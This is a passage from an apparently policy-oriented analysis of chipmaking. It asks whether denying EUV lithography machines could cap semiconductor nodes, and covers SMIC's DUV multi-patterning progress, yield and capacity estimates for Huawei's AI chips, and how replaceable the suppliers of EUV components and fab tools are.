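| "3 nm" | about 24 nm | Quadruple patterning | Double patterning |
| "2 nm" | about 20 nm | Quadruple patterning, just | Double patterning |

Actual processes can have wider pitches than this. Intel's 18A, which has its power wiring on the back of the chip, uses a 32 nm wire pitch. Gates are easier to pattern than wires, and double patterning can produce them even at "2 nm".

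On resolution alone, no current node needs EUV. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, describes patent applications in which the company aims for a minimum pitch of 24 nm. EUV users can't avoid multi-patterning either, because near a 20 nm pitch, random variation in how the resist responds spoils EUV's image. *Variable Cell Height Track Pitch Scaling Beyond Lithography*, also by chentfred, discusses ways to combine EUV with spacers for the "2 nm" generation.

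### Why the floor is hard to reach in a factory

Spacers remove one alignment problem but introduce another, called pitch walking, in which gaps that should be equal come out uneven. For example, cores 19 nm wide at a 76 nm pitch, with spacers 19 nm thick, should leave gaps of 19 nm. If the cores print 2 nm too wide, the gap where a core stood grows to 21 nm and the gap next to it shrinks to 17 nm. SAQP uses two rounds of spacers, so the error can occur in either round.

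A bigger problem is that spacers only make long, unbroken lines. They wrap around each core in a closed loop, but a circuit needs separate wires of many lengths, so the fab has to cut the loops with further exposures. At a 30 nm pitch, each cut must sever one line and miss its neighbours 30 nm away on either side. Fabs can make alternate lines out of different materials, so that etching one set doesn't affect the other, but each set then needs its own cut mask. SemiWiki puts the minimum after SAQP at two cut masks and notes that the cuts may need double patterning if an immersion machine prints them.

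EUV is especially useful for making cuts. In 2017 the Belgian research centre imec proposed a hybrid process for wires at a 32 nm pitch that used immersion SAQP to make the lines and EUV to cut them. *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, by chentfred, describes a DUV-only route to 5 nm patented by SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker tied to Huawei. This route makes cuts in the first spacers before the second stage begins.

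SAQP also limits designers, because it naturally produces lines in pairs, with little choice of width or spacing. SMIC's patent applications describe dividing the chip into zones to get around this limit, some with dense SAQP lines and others with coarser lines that are made by repeated exposure and can be more varied.

According to a South Korean analysis on SemiWiki, a critical "5 nm" layer takes one or two exposures with EUV and at least four with DUV. Each extra exposure requires more coating, etching and inspection, any of which can damage the wafer. If forty added steps each ruined 1% of the chips, about a third of the chips would be lost.

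Some specialists think the penalty for using DUV instead of EUV is small. In *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*, chentfred compares a scheme using five DUV masks with one using one EUV mask and three DUV masks, for nodes of 1 to 1.4 nm, and prefers the first for its cost, throughput and availability. But the comparison is theoretical, covers only one kind of layer, and doesn't include the effect on yield of using similar schemes on a dozen layers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel can buy either kind of machine, know their own yields, and have all chosen to spend heavily on EUV.

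### What SMIC has made without EUV

The Dutch government has blocked EUV exports to China since 2019, while ASML has kept selling immersion machines there. China's fabs therefore provide a natural experiment in whether smaller nodes require EUV, though US restrictions on other chipmaking tools and design software complicate it.

Chipmakers can produce "7 nm" chips without EUV machines. TSMC's original 7 nm process used DUV alone, and the company first used EUV in a successor, N7+. Intel also used only DUV for its comparably dense "10 nm" process.

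SMIC has shipped three versions of its own process. The N+2 measurements below are calculated from the percentage changes STEEL Team and colleagues report between the last two versions.

| SMIC process | Known in products since | Gate pitch | Cell height | Tightest metal pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | 2022 | – | – | – |
| N+2 | August 2023 (Huawei Mate 60 Pro) | 63 nm | 252 nm | 40 nm |
| N+3 | Late 2025 (Huawei Mate 80 series) | 57 nm | 228 nm | 32.5 nm |

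The N+3 teardown closely matches the theory. The second and third wiring layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, and their cross-sections look like double patterning. The lowest layer's 32.5 nm pitch is below the minimum for double patterning, and the team found line widths there alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nm, consistent with SAQP. The transistor fins fit a 128 nm core pattern divided by four. SMIC has essentially reached the limit of double patterning, and shrinking the second and third wiring layers any further will require SAQP there too.

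TSMC's N6 has almost the same density as SMIC's process and needs only double patterning for its wires. SMIC reached that density partly by stacking contacts on top of the transistors, which N6 does not do.

SMIC also compares best on density. The main core of Huawei's N+3 chip draws 4.5 watts, while the low-power core of a current Apple chip does 20% more integer work while drawing 1 watt. Some of that difference comes from Apple's core design rather than the fab.

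### Whether SMIC has a 5 nm process

For years, predictions of a Chinese 5 nm chip have gone further than the evidence supports. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, thought SMIC could reach the 5 nm class with ASML machines it already owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Cannot Halt China's Semiconductor Advance to 5nm*. In February 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC hoped to make 5 nm phone chips that year. A year later, a Korean brokerage expected the company to finish developing the process in 2025.

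The chip released in late 2025 was made on SMIC's N+3 process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) called it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and Tom's Hardware placed it between 7 and 5 nm. STEEL Team and colleagues agree that N+3 falls short of 5 nm. They estimate that a future SMIC process, N+4, could match TSMC's 5 nm generation at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 has 113 million, 18% fewer.

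PauseAI's statement that SMIC can make 5 nm chips looks premature. Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in September 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026). Its main new feature is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* describes LogicFolding as a way to get more out of the processes Huawei can already use.

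N+4 is plausible but harder than N+3 was. STEEL Team and colleagues think it would need SAQP on the third wiring layer and probably the second, along with narrower gaps between the two kinds of transistor in each cell. A later N+5 could reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre by moving power wiring to the back of the wafer. TSMC's N3P, an improved "3 nm" process, already has roughly 224 million, according to the research group Epoch AI. SMIC would therefore still be well short of "3 nm" even if both N+4 and N+5 succeeded.

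### Where the cost and yield figures come from

The American Enterprise Institute says that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. These figures are less reliable than they look, and the yield figure seems to describe a different process.

For both figures, the institute cites T0@st's March 2025 TechPowerUp article, *SMIC Reportedly On Track to Finalize 5 nm Process in 2025*. The article includes the 40 to 50% figure, but it gives the yield as "roughly one-third" and never mentions 20%. Its source was a social media post summarising a report from the Korean brokerage Kiwoom Securities. Wccftech covered the same post and gave the yield as 33%.

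Very similar numbers had appeared a year earlier in the *Financial Times* story, whose text is in Today in the Markets' *China on cusp of next-generation chip production despite US curbs*. Three unnamed people close to Chinese chip companies said that SMIC was charging 40 to 50% more than TSMC for 5 and 7 nm products. The newspaper also put SMIC's yield at less than a third of TSMC's. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* interpreted this as the 7 nm yield, which makes sense because SMIC had no 5 nm chips on sale.

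Kiwoom's numbers seem likely to have come from that source, but they differ from it in three ways. Kiwoom describes a price as a cost and uses a figure for two nodes as a figure for 5 nm. It also gives the yield as one third, whereas the source gave it as a third of TSMC's yield, which is lower because TSMC also scraps some of its chips.

If a fab gets a third as many working chips from each wafer, each chip costs three times as much, before counting the extra steps. So either SMIC's yield was better than the newspaper's sources said, or its price didn't cover its costs and someone was absorbing a large loss. Engineers quoted by Asia Times in 2024 thought that making 5 nm chips with DUV, at yields of 30 to 40%, could cost several times as much as making them with EUV.

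The 20% figure probably comes from a Reuters report on the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, which SMIC makes on N+2, a 7 nm process. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) summarises the report. According to DIGITIMES, the yield had risen to nearly 40% by early 2025, so the figure was also out of date when the institute published it in April 2026.

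A manufacturing process can be good enough for phone chips but poor for AI chips, which are much larger. Defects land on a wafer roughly at random, so the share of working chips falls exponentially as chip area increases. The 910C's logic dies (the separate pieces of silicon that do its computing) measure about 665 square millimetres each. If 20% of them work, the wafer has about 0.24 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, about 71% of 140 square millimetre phone chips would work.

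TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that for N+3 and doubted that the process would be viable for data centres. Huawei has since partly worked around the problem with smaller dies. Epoch AI says that Huawei's Ascend 950 uses N+3 dies of about 400 square millimetres, probably to improve yield. At the defect rate above, the smaller size would raise yield from 20% to about 38%.

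### What 90 immersion machines could print

The American Enterprise Institute also estimates that the immersion machines China bought in 2024 could alone support several million 7 nm wafers a year. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines that year, and Chinese buyers accounted for about 70% of those sales, or roughly 90 machines. Each can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million exposures a year if it runs nonstop.

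The estimate of three million wafers is generous. It would leave 72 exposures per wafer, but the institute itself counts more than 80 lithography steps on a 7 nm chip before any doubling. The estimate holds only if older machines expose many of the easier layers and the immersion scanners run almost without stopping.

A more cautious estimate assumes that the scanners run two-thirds of the time and handle every layer themselves. It also doubles the 80 steps to 160, based on the top of the institute's range for the extra scanner time that multi-patterning takes, and uses the large 910C die at the old yield of 20%.

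| Quantity | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|
| Immersion machines sold to China in 2024 | 90 |
| Exposures per machine per year | 1.6 million |
| Exposures per finished wafer | 160 |
| Finished wafers per year | 900,000 |
| Whole dies per wafer | 80 |
| Working dies per wafer, at 20% yield | 16 |
| Working dies per year | 14.4 million |

Huawei's reported target for 2026 was 1.6 million dies. Even on these pessimistic assumptions, ten of the 90 machines bought in one year could meet that target. At a 40% yield, five would be enough. @lithos_graphein (2026), a lithography engineer with 30 years in the industry, estimates in *Lithography War* that China has about 350 advanced immersion scanners in total.

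Many of these machines print older chips, memory or phone processors rather than AI chips. Huawei once planned to supply 70 million smartphones. If each used a 140 square millimetre chip and the yield was 71%, SMIC would have to make about 220,000 wafers for them. Even so, the gap is far too wide for a shortage of scanners to explain Huawei's target.

### What held back China's AI chips in 2026

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, argued that memory was the real bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor, and China makes little of it. Patel and colleagues expected domestic HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but thought Huawei could make more than 5 million with enough memory.

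Huawei has done better than that forecast, mostly by using less HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, half of them a model with slower, phone-like memory. Most of the rest use HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. At two logic dies per unit, that is about 3 million dies, nearly double the reported target, although some came from an old stockpile of TSMC-made dies.

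By mid-2026, however, processor wafers were also scarce. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) called SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC was running at 93.7% of capacity and raising prices. Those figures cover the whole company, including its older processes, but they don't suggest that production lines were idle for lack of memory.

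Both accounts can be right, since memory may limit Huawei while the other chipmakers compete for the remaining wafers. A shortage of wafers also need not come from a shortage of scanners. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. That is less than the 900,000 in the cautious estimate above, which counts only the scanners sold in 2024. The wafer shortage more likely comes from poor yields, from a lack of the deposition, etching and inspection tools that multi-patterning uses heavily, or from scanners being used for other products.

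The supply of wafers may also grow without any new process. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, on the government's instructions, according to STEEL Team and colleagues.

Lithography has a clearer effect on each chip's performance. N+3 has about half the transistor density of N3P, the process for Nvidia's next generation of chips, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead until 2030. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. As Chinese memory production grows, it expects the main constraint to begin shifting from memory to the performance of each chip by 2028, and the lack of EUV would then limit Chinese output more than it does now.

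### What denial has done at each node

Denying China EUV machines made its 7 nm chips more expensive but barely delayed them. TSMC introduced its 7 nm process in 2018, and SMIC followed four or five years later. Lapedus dates SMIC's process to 2023 in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, but SMIC's first 7 nm chips were on sale in 2022. SMIC had also been about four years behind at the previous generation, when it could still hope to buy EUV machines.

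SMIC is years behind TSMC at 5 nm, and the delay is still growing. Huawei sold phones with TSMC's 5 nm chips in 2020, and five years later SMIC's N+3 process still had not matched that density. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip on N+4 in late 2028. If phones get N+4 a year earlier, as would be normal, SMIC will reach 5 nm density about seven years after TSMC.

Denying China EUV machines has so far kept it from producing 3 nm chips. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) can achieve the pitches required, but no company has put a process that dense into production without EUV. The Lowy Institute suggests that falling yields could make doing so impractical, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay in the 5 to 7 nm range until at least the end of the decade. China's own EUV machines could change that, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them before 2030.

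Chipmakers don't need EUV machines for 7 nm, it is doubtful that they need them for 5 nm, and they probably do need them in practice from 3 nm onwards. Controlling EUV machines is therefore good enough for a cap at the "2 nm" level, since a fab without them has no known affordable way to get there. To hold the world at 7 nm, governments would also have to control immersion machines, hundreds of which are already running in China.

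## Who makes the machines and which of them cannot be replaced

A cap at the "2 nm" level works only if nobody but ASML can sell a fab an EUV machine. Such a supply is often called a chokepoint, meaning that it is indispensable, very few firms make it, it is hard to replace, and an identifiable government has legal power over it. But ASML assembles its machines largely from other companies' parts, and a fab also needs many other tools and materials. Some of these come from a single firm and others from three or four close competitors. How hard a supplier is to replace depends on who could take over if it stopped delivering, how good the substitute would be, and how many years the switch would take.

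### ASML's output and prices

ASML makes few EUV machines. It recorded sales of 44 standard machines and four High-NA machines in 2025, according to *Financial performance*, part of its annual report for that year. Output is now rising quickly. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028.

| Year | Standard EUV machines | High-NA machines | Basis |
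|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | Sales |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | Sales |
| 2026 | about 65 | – | Capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | – | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | – | Under study in July 2026 |

By October, ASML expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 and was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers have asked about ordering for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, cautions that these inquiries are not sales and that customers can still change their forecasts. So far the forecasts have risen. In January, ASML (2026) expected sales of €34 to 39 billion for the year, and by October it expected €44 to 45 billion.

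Floor space does not seem to be limiting ASML's expansion. ASML told investors on its July call that the planned expansion needs no new clean rooms, and that it would work with its suppliers if demand rose further, according to a summary by the Taiwanese investment site Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

ASML doesn't publish a price list, but its accounts allow an estimate. It sold two more High-NA machines in 2025 than in 2024, and its High-NA sales rose by €0.7 billion, or roughly €350 million per extra machine. Total EUV sales were about €8.3 billion in 2024. Subtracting that year's two High-NA machines leaves €7.6 billion for 42 standard ones, or about €180 million each. Sales of standard machines rose by €2.6 billion in 2025, which brings their average price to about €230 million. Most of the increase probably comes from a newer model that exposes 37% more wafers an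 hour than its predecessor. Prices are likely to rise again in 2027, when Statementdog expects ASML to sell mainly this model and an even newer one.

A fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month, with 20 EUV exposures per wafer, needs roughly 18 EUV machines. This assumes each machine is rated at 220 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time, which gives about 112,000 exposures a month. ASML's whole capacity for 2026 would equip between three and four such fabs, and memory makers want many of the same machines.

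Refusing a machine to one customer costs ASML little, because the queue is long and the machine can go to the next customer. A node cap that governments enforced by stopping EUV sales to everyone would leave ASML with no other buyers. At the 2025 average price, 65 machines bring in about €15 billion, a third of the sales ASML expects for 2026.

### Who could replace ASML

The obvious candidates to replace ASML are Nikon and Canon, the two Japanese companies it names as its main competitors in DUV. Nikon built a full-field EUV prototype in the late 2000s but never turned it into a product, and Canon dropped its EUV programme. Nikon still sells immersion scanners, though far fewer than ASML.

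Judging by ASML's history, Nikon or Canon would probably need ten to fifteen years to build an EUV machine that a fab could rely on, or less if AI speeds up the engineering. ASML took 12 years to get from its first EUV test machines, delivered to research centres in 2006, to its first machine meant for volume production, shipped in 2018. It introduced its present platform in 2013. A newcomer would know that the method works, which ASML did not, but it would have to recruit engineers and find parts that ASML already has under contract. China's attempt to build such a machine started earlier and has different resources.

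ASML buys about 80% of each machine, by value, from roughly 900 suppliers. Most of the parts have more than one possible maker, but the mirrors have only one.

### Zeiss and the mirrors

Carl Zeiss SMT, in Oberkochen in southern Germany, makes the optics for every EUV machine. It also makes the lenses for ASML's DUV scanners, so a halt at Zeiss would stop production of both kinds of machine.

The precision the mirrors need follows from the wavelength. A common rule in optics, the Maréchal criterion, counts an imaging system as nearly perfect if the typical error in the light wave leaving it is below one-fourteenth of a wavelength. For 13.5 nm light, that is 0.96 nm for the whole system. A bump on a mirror counts double, because light travels the extra distance both on the way in and on the way out. The projection optics of a standard EUV machine have six mirrors, and if their errors are independent,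 they add up as the square root of six, or about 2.45. The typical error allowed on each mirror is then:

0.96 / (2 × 2.45) = 0.2 nm

For EUV light, the Maréchal criterion allows errors about the width of a silicon atom, and chipmaking requires even smaller errors. For 193 nm light, the criterion allows errors fourteen times larger.

Polishing can correct only errors that can be measured, so Zeiss had to develop measuring instruments along with the mirrors. A large mirror sags under its own weight by much more than 0.2 nm, and the measurement has to account for that. Zeiss built vacuum chambers for measuring the larger High-NA mirrors.

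The reflective coating is just as demanding. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light. The light reflects about ten times between the source and the wafer, which leaves about 2.8% of it. If a competitor's mirrors reflected 65%, 1.3% would remain, and the scanner would print at less than half the speed or need a light source about twice as powerful.

Other companies can make good EUV mirrors on a small scale. Zygo, an American optics firm, built a projection system with a numerical aperture of 0.5 for research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It has two mirrors and prints an area a fraction of a millimetre across, whereas a production scanner exposes 26 by 33 mm. Zygo's system shows that others understand the physics, but making six much larger mirrors for each of 65 machines a year is much harder. A full replacement would probably take eight to twelve years.

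The mirrors have no second source, mainly because a rival maker would have only one possible customer, ASML, which owns part of Zeiss SMT. The two firms describe themselves as "two companies, one business". ASML bought 24.9% of Zeiss SMT in 2017 for €1 billion, and the Zeiss group kept the rest. As part of the deal, ASML agreed to contribute about €760 million over six years towards research, equipment and other costs for High-NA optics.

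ASML depends on Zeiss for the optics in its EUV machines, and Zeiss has no other customer for production EUV optics. A commercial dispute between the two is therefore unlikely to stop deliveries for long, but a government order could.

### The light source and its laser

Cymer, in San Diego, makes the machine's light source, which produces EUV light from tin droplets. ASML bought the company in 2013 because weak light sources were delaying the EUV programme. Sources at the time produced a few tens of watts at best, and fabs needed about 250. ASML says it demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in 2025, which should eventually let each machine expose more wafers an hour.

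In DUV, Cymer competes with Gigaphoton, a Japanese company owned by the machinery maker Komatsu. It sells the same kind of gas laser, and some ASML scanners use it. Gigaphoton also spent years developing a tin-droplet EUV source and got as far as a pilot version, but it never went into a commercial scanner. Because of that work, a replacement EUV source seems more likely to take four to seven years than the decade or so needed for mirrors. The first versions would probably be weaker and less reliable.

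The carbon dioxide laser that strikes the droplets comes from TRUMPF, a family-owned German maker of machine tools and industrial lasers. The laser passes a weak pulse through a chain of amplifiers until the average power reaches tens of kilowatts. TRUMPF says each system has about 457,000 parts. TRUMPF has no competitor in production machines, but Mitsubishi Electric built amplifiers for Gigaphoton's pilot source and could probably develop a replacement in three to five years. High-power carbon dioxide lasers have other industrial uses, so the skills needed to build them are less rare than those at Zeiss.

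### Etching and deposition

Two American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Japan's Tokyo Electron dominate the market for tools that add material to the wafer or remove it. Estimates of their market shares from the first half of the 2020s broadly agree, though the figures vary with the year and how analysts define each category. Lam has a little under half of the etching market, Tokyo Electron about a quarter and Applied Materials less than a fifth. In chemical vapour deposition, which grows films from gases, none of the three has much more than a third.

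Some narrower categories are more concentrated. Applied Materials has around 80% of the market for physical vapour deposition, which fabs use to lay down thin metal films. ASM International, a Dutch company that helped found ASML, has more than half of the market for single-wafer atomic layer deposition. This method builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, and the wrap-around gates of the "2 nm" generation depend on it.

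If Lam stopped delivering, a fab would face serious delays, because it tunes each process step to a particular machine. Moving a step to a Tokyo Electron machine means adjusting gases, temperatures and timing and checking that yield hasn't fallen, which can take months. With hundreds of steps to move, the work might take a year or two. But the replacement machines already exist, so the fab would only have to adapt them.

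Competition authorities have helped keep toolmakers separate. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron abandoned a merger in 2015 after the US Justice Department objected that it would reduce competition in equipment for making advanced chips.

China also has credible alternatives here. AMEC makes etching machines good enough that TSMC has used some of them on advanced lines. NAURA, China's largest toolmaker, sells etching, deposition and furnace equipment, and Piotech specialises in deposition. None of them matches the leaders at every step, and the gap is widest at the most difficult ones.

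Flash memory is the best test of how well controls on etching and deposition tools work. Its makers increase capacity mainly by stacking more layers of cells, so they depend more on these tools than on fine lithography. In late 2022, American controls cut off YMTC, China's main producer, from the best American tools. By early 2025, it was selling chips with more than 250 layers, about as many as its foreign competitors. YMTC still had foreign machines from before the controls, so this isn't evidence that Chinese tools alone could make such chips. But the controls didn't stop progress in the kind of chip that depends most on etching and deposition.

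Controlling etching and deposition tools can still help, since multi-patterning relies on them heavily. But it would be much less effective for a lasting cap than controlling EUV optics. Governments would have to restrain several competing firms in different countries, and any firm that kept selling could take much of the others' business. Chinese firms would also have less catching up to do.

### The less visible monopolies

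Some of the most concentrated markets are for equipment used alongside the scanner. Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it after exposure, and says it makes all of those used with EUV scanners in production. Japan's SCREEN makes similar machines for older processes, and China's Kingsemi has begun to compete in that market. To supply machines for EUV, either would need to improve cleanliness and uniformity considerably, but the basic technology is well known.

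KLA, in California, has more than half of the market for equipment that measures and inspects wafers, and a much larger share in some categories. Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech and Onto Innovation compete with parts of its range, as does China's Skyverse at a lower level. When Lam tried to buy KLA, Justice Department officials worried that Lam could hold back rival toolmakers by limiting their access to KLA's equipment, which suggests that the equipment had no good substitutes. The companies dropped the deal in 2016. A fab without KLA's latest tools could still make chips, but it would find defects later and improve its yield more slowly.

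Masks have their own supply chain. A mask starts as a blank, a plate of glass that barely expands when heated, coated with reflective layers like those on an EUV mirror. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all EUV blanks, with Hoya well ahead. Veeco, an American firm, makes the machines that deposit the layers. Mask shops write the pattern using instruments with many thousands of electron beams. These come from IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian company majority-owned by Intel, or from Japan's NuFlare. Each of them has at least one working competitor, so losing one would cause a shortage but not a complete halt.

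Lasertec, the leading supplier of machines for inspecting finished masks, is harder to replace. This Japanese company is the only one that sells machines that use EUV light to find defects on patterned EUV masks. EUV is used, again, because of its short wavelength. Suppose a speck under the reflective layers lifts them by 3.4 nm. Light reflected there travels 6.8 nm less than light reflected beside it. That is half an EUV wavelength, so the two cancel and a dark spot appears on the chip. For a 193 nm inspection machine, the same difference is only 3.5% of a wavelength, so the machine may miss the bump.

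Mask shops can work around this by inspecting with DUV light or electron beams, then printing test wafers and looking for a flaw that repeats in every exposure. The industry made its first EUV chips before Lasertec's machine was available. Going back to those methods would take more time and lower yields, but production would still be possible.

Four Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm) make most of the world's advanced photoresists, and Japanese companies have around 90% of the market for EUV resists. Chinese firms such as Nata sell some resist for 193 nm light but have no established EUV product.

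In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of EUV resist and two other chemicals to South Korea. Samsung's fabs kept running. Samsung reportedly bought resist from a JSR joint venture in Belgium, and Japan approved the first shipments within weeks. South Korea then funded local production, and about three years later Samsung began using an EUV resist from the Korean company Dongjin Semichem. This suggests that a determined customer can bring in a new supplier, for at least some layers, in about three years. Japan never imposed a full ban, so it is unclear how long Samsung could have lasted without any Japanese resist.

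### The replaceability test

The table applies the test to each supplier. The market shares are approximate. The last column is a judgement based on how long similar products took to develop, and it assumes that the replacement has money and government permission but gets no help from the company that stopped.

| Supplier and product | Share | Likeliest replacement outside China | Chinese competitor | Quality at first | Years |
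|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, EUV machines | 100% | Nikon or Canon | None selling | Nothing usable | 10–15 |
| Zeiss SMT, EUV optics | 100% | None ready; Nikon or Zygo might try | None selling | Nothing usable | 8–12 |
| Cymer, EUV light source | 100% | Gigaphoton | None selling | Less power | 4–7 |
| TRUMPF, drive laser | 100% | Mitsubishi Electric | None selling | Less power | 3–5 |
| Lasertec, EUV mask inspection with EUV light | 100% | KLA, with other methods | None selling | Misses some defects | 3–5 |
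| KLA, wafer inspection | Over 50% | Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech | Skyverse | Slower, lower yield | 3–6 |
| Tokyo Electron, resist coating | 90% | SCREEN | Kingsemi | More defects | 2–4 |
| Applied Materials, metal films | 80% | Ulvac, Tokyo Electron | NAURA | Somewhat worse | 2–3 |
| ASM International, atomic layer deposition | Over 50% | Tokyo Electron, Lam | Piotech, NAURA | Close for most steps | 1–3 |
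| Lam Research, etching | Just under 50% | Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, NAURA | Close for most steps | 1–2 |
| Hoya, EUV mask blanks | Most | AGC | None at volume | Equal, but too few | 1–3 |
| IMS, multi-beam mask writers | Most | NuFlare | None selling | Close | 1–2 |
| Any one Japanese maker of EUV resist | Varies | The other three | None at volume | Close | 1–2 |

Market share is a poor guide to how hard a company is to replace. Tokyo Electron has 90% of the market for resist coating, but it would probably keep that share for only a few years against a serious competitor. Lasertec has its entire market, but fabs once managed without its machine. ASML and Zeiss are harder to replace because a competitor would have to start with technology that no other company outside China has brought close to production.

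### Why one refusal can be enough

Economists call two inputs complements when each is useful only with the other, and substitutes when one can take the other's place. The parts of an EUV machine are complements. If each machine needs one set of mirrors, one light source and one drive laser, the number of machines ASML can build is:

machines = the smallest of (sets of mirrors, light sources, drive lasers)

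With 65 light sources, 65 lasers and no mirrors, the answer is zero. Sixty-five spare lasers wouldn't help.

Production is much easier to halt when each supplier makes an indispensable part than when suppliers compete. Suppose three governments each have a 20% chance of refusing exports and decide independently. If each controls a different indispensable part, one refusal stops production, and the chance of a halt is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If each is instead home to one of three interchangeable toolmakers, production stops only if all three refuse, and the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8%. In practice allies influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the difference. EUV fits the first case, while etching is close to the second because the three leading firms can do much of one another's work.

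Two fires show, on a small scale, what happens when production of ASML's components is interrupted. In December 2018, a fire at Prodrive, a Dutch electronics supplier, led ASML to expect delays to about €300 million of the following quarter's sales. In January 2022, a fire damaged an ASML plant in Berlin that made wafer clamps for EUV machines, but ASML worked around the damage and still met its output plans. One missing component can hold up a machine worth hundreds of millions of euros, but a short interruption does little harm if there are stocks and the supplier is trying to recover.

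The same logic also gives a veto to countries that proponents of a cap rarely count as enforcers. ASML's machines contain rare earth magnets, and China dominates the supply of rare earths. When China announced export controls on them in 2025, ASML had been preparing for such restrictions for more than a year, and it reported no material effect on customers. China then suspended some of the controls until November 2026. Control over magnets gives less leverage than control over mirrors, since ASML needs only small quantities of magnets and can stockpile them.

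Because chipmaking tools are complements, a country shut out of every tool on the list has to replace all of them, but it can work on them at the same time, so the slowest project determines the delay. If developing replacement optics takes ten years and developing replacement etching machines takes three, adding a ban on etching machines to a ban on EUV lengthens the delay very little. The etching ban could still help by spreading the country's engineers more thinly, and it gives some insurance in case the optics are ready sooner than expected.

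The third premise therefore holds for about a decade, and it depends mainly on Zeiss's mirrors and ASML's ability to turn them into a working machine. If either company refused to supply them, no customer could get new EUV machines. The refusal would affect the hundreds of machines already in fabs only if it extended to the parts and servicing that keep them running.

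## Fabs that already own EUV machines

By the end of 2026, chipmakers outside China should own roughly 340 EUV machines. ASML had shipped more than 200 by May 2024, according to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, and its later sales and 2026 capacity account for the rest. TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 56% in 2023. That share has probably fallen since, because memory makers are now buying heavily. South Korea, home of Samsung and the memory maker SK hynix, accounted for 45% of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% a quarter earlier. If TSMC has 45 to 56% of the machines today, it owns 150 to 190.

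Refusing to sell new machines would keep out companies that have none. It would do much less to a company with 150.

### What TSMC, Intel and Samsung could do without another delivery

None of the processes in TSMC's published plans up to 2029 needs High-NA EUV. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) and production dates from TSMC.

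| Process | Volume production | Density gain TSMC expects |
|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | 7–10% over N2P, for a mixed chip |
| N2U | 2028 | 2–3% over N2P, for logic |
| A14 | 2028 | 23% over N2, for logic |
| A13 | 2029 | 6% over A14, for logic |
| A12 | 2029 | Not disclosed |

By 2029, TSMC expects to make logic about 30% denser than N2's (1.23 × 1.06) with the type of machine it already owns. A cap set 5% above N2's density would forbid A14, but a ban on High-NA sales would not stop TSMC from making it.

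TSMC is avoiding High-NA EUV because of the machines' price. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, told reporters that the company's engineers keep finding ways to manage without it, though "one day they may have to use it". TrendForce reports that multi-patterning with standard EUV becomes harder to use as nodes approach "1 nm". Denying TSMC High-NA machines would therefore probably not hold it back before the 2030s.

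TSMC is building new fabs in several countries, so its plans depend on ASML continuing to deliver standard EUV machines. As a rough estimate, if TSMC has 150 machines that each expose 160 wafers an hour and run 70% of the time, they make about 12 million exposures a month, enough for 610,000 wafers with 20 EUV exposures each. If A14 needed 25 exposures, the same machines could handle 490,000 wafers, a fifth fewer. But with logic 23% denser, those wafers would hold nearly as many transistors as before. A halt in deliveries would therefore cap TSMC's capacity only loosely. TSMC would have to close older lines to open new ones, but it could still move to the next node.

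Upgrades would loosen even that limit. ASML sells packages that turn older machines into improved models, and it earned €2.76 billion from servicing and upgrades in the second quarter of 2026, almost 30% of its sales. ASML's best standard machine exposes 230 wafers an hour, against 160 for the previous model, and the company expects to reach 330 by 2031. Going from 160 to 330 would roughly double a fleet's output without adding any machines, though ASML may not be able to bring its oldest machines up to that speed.

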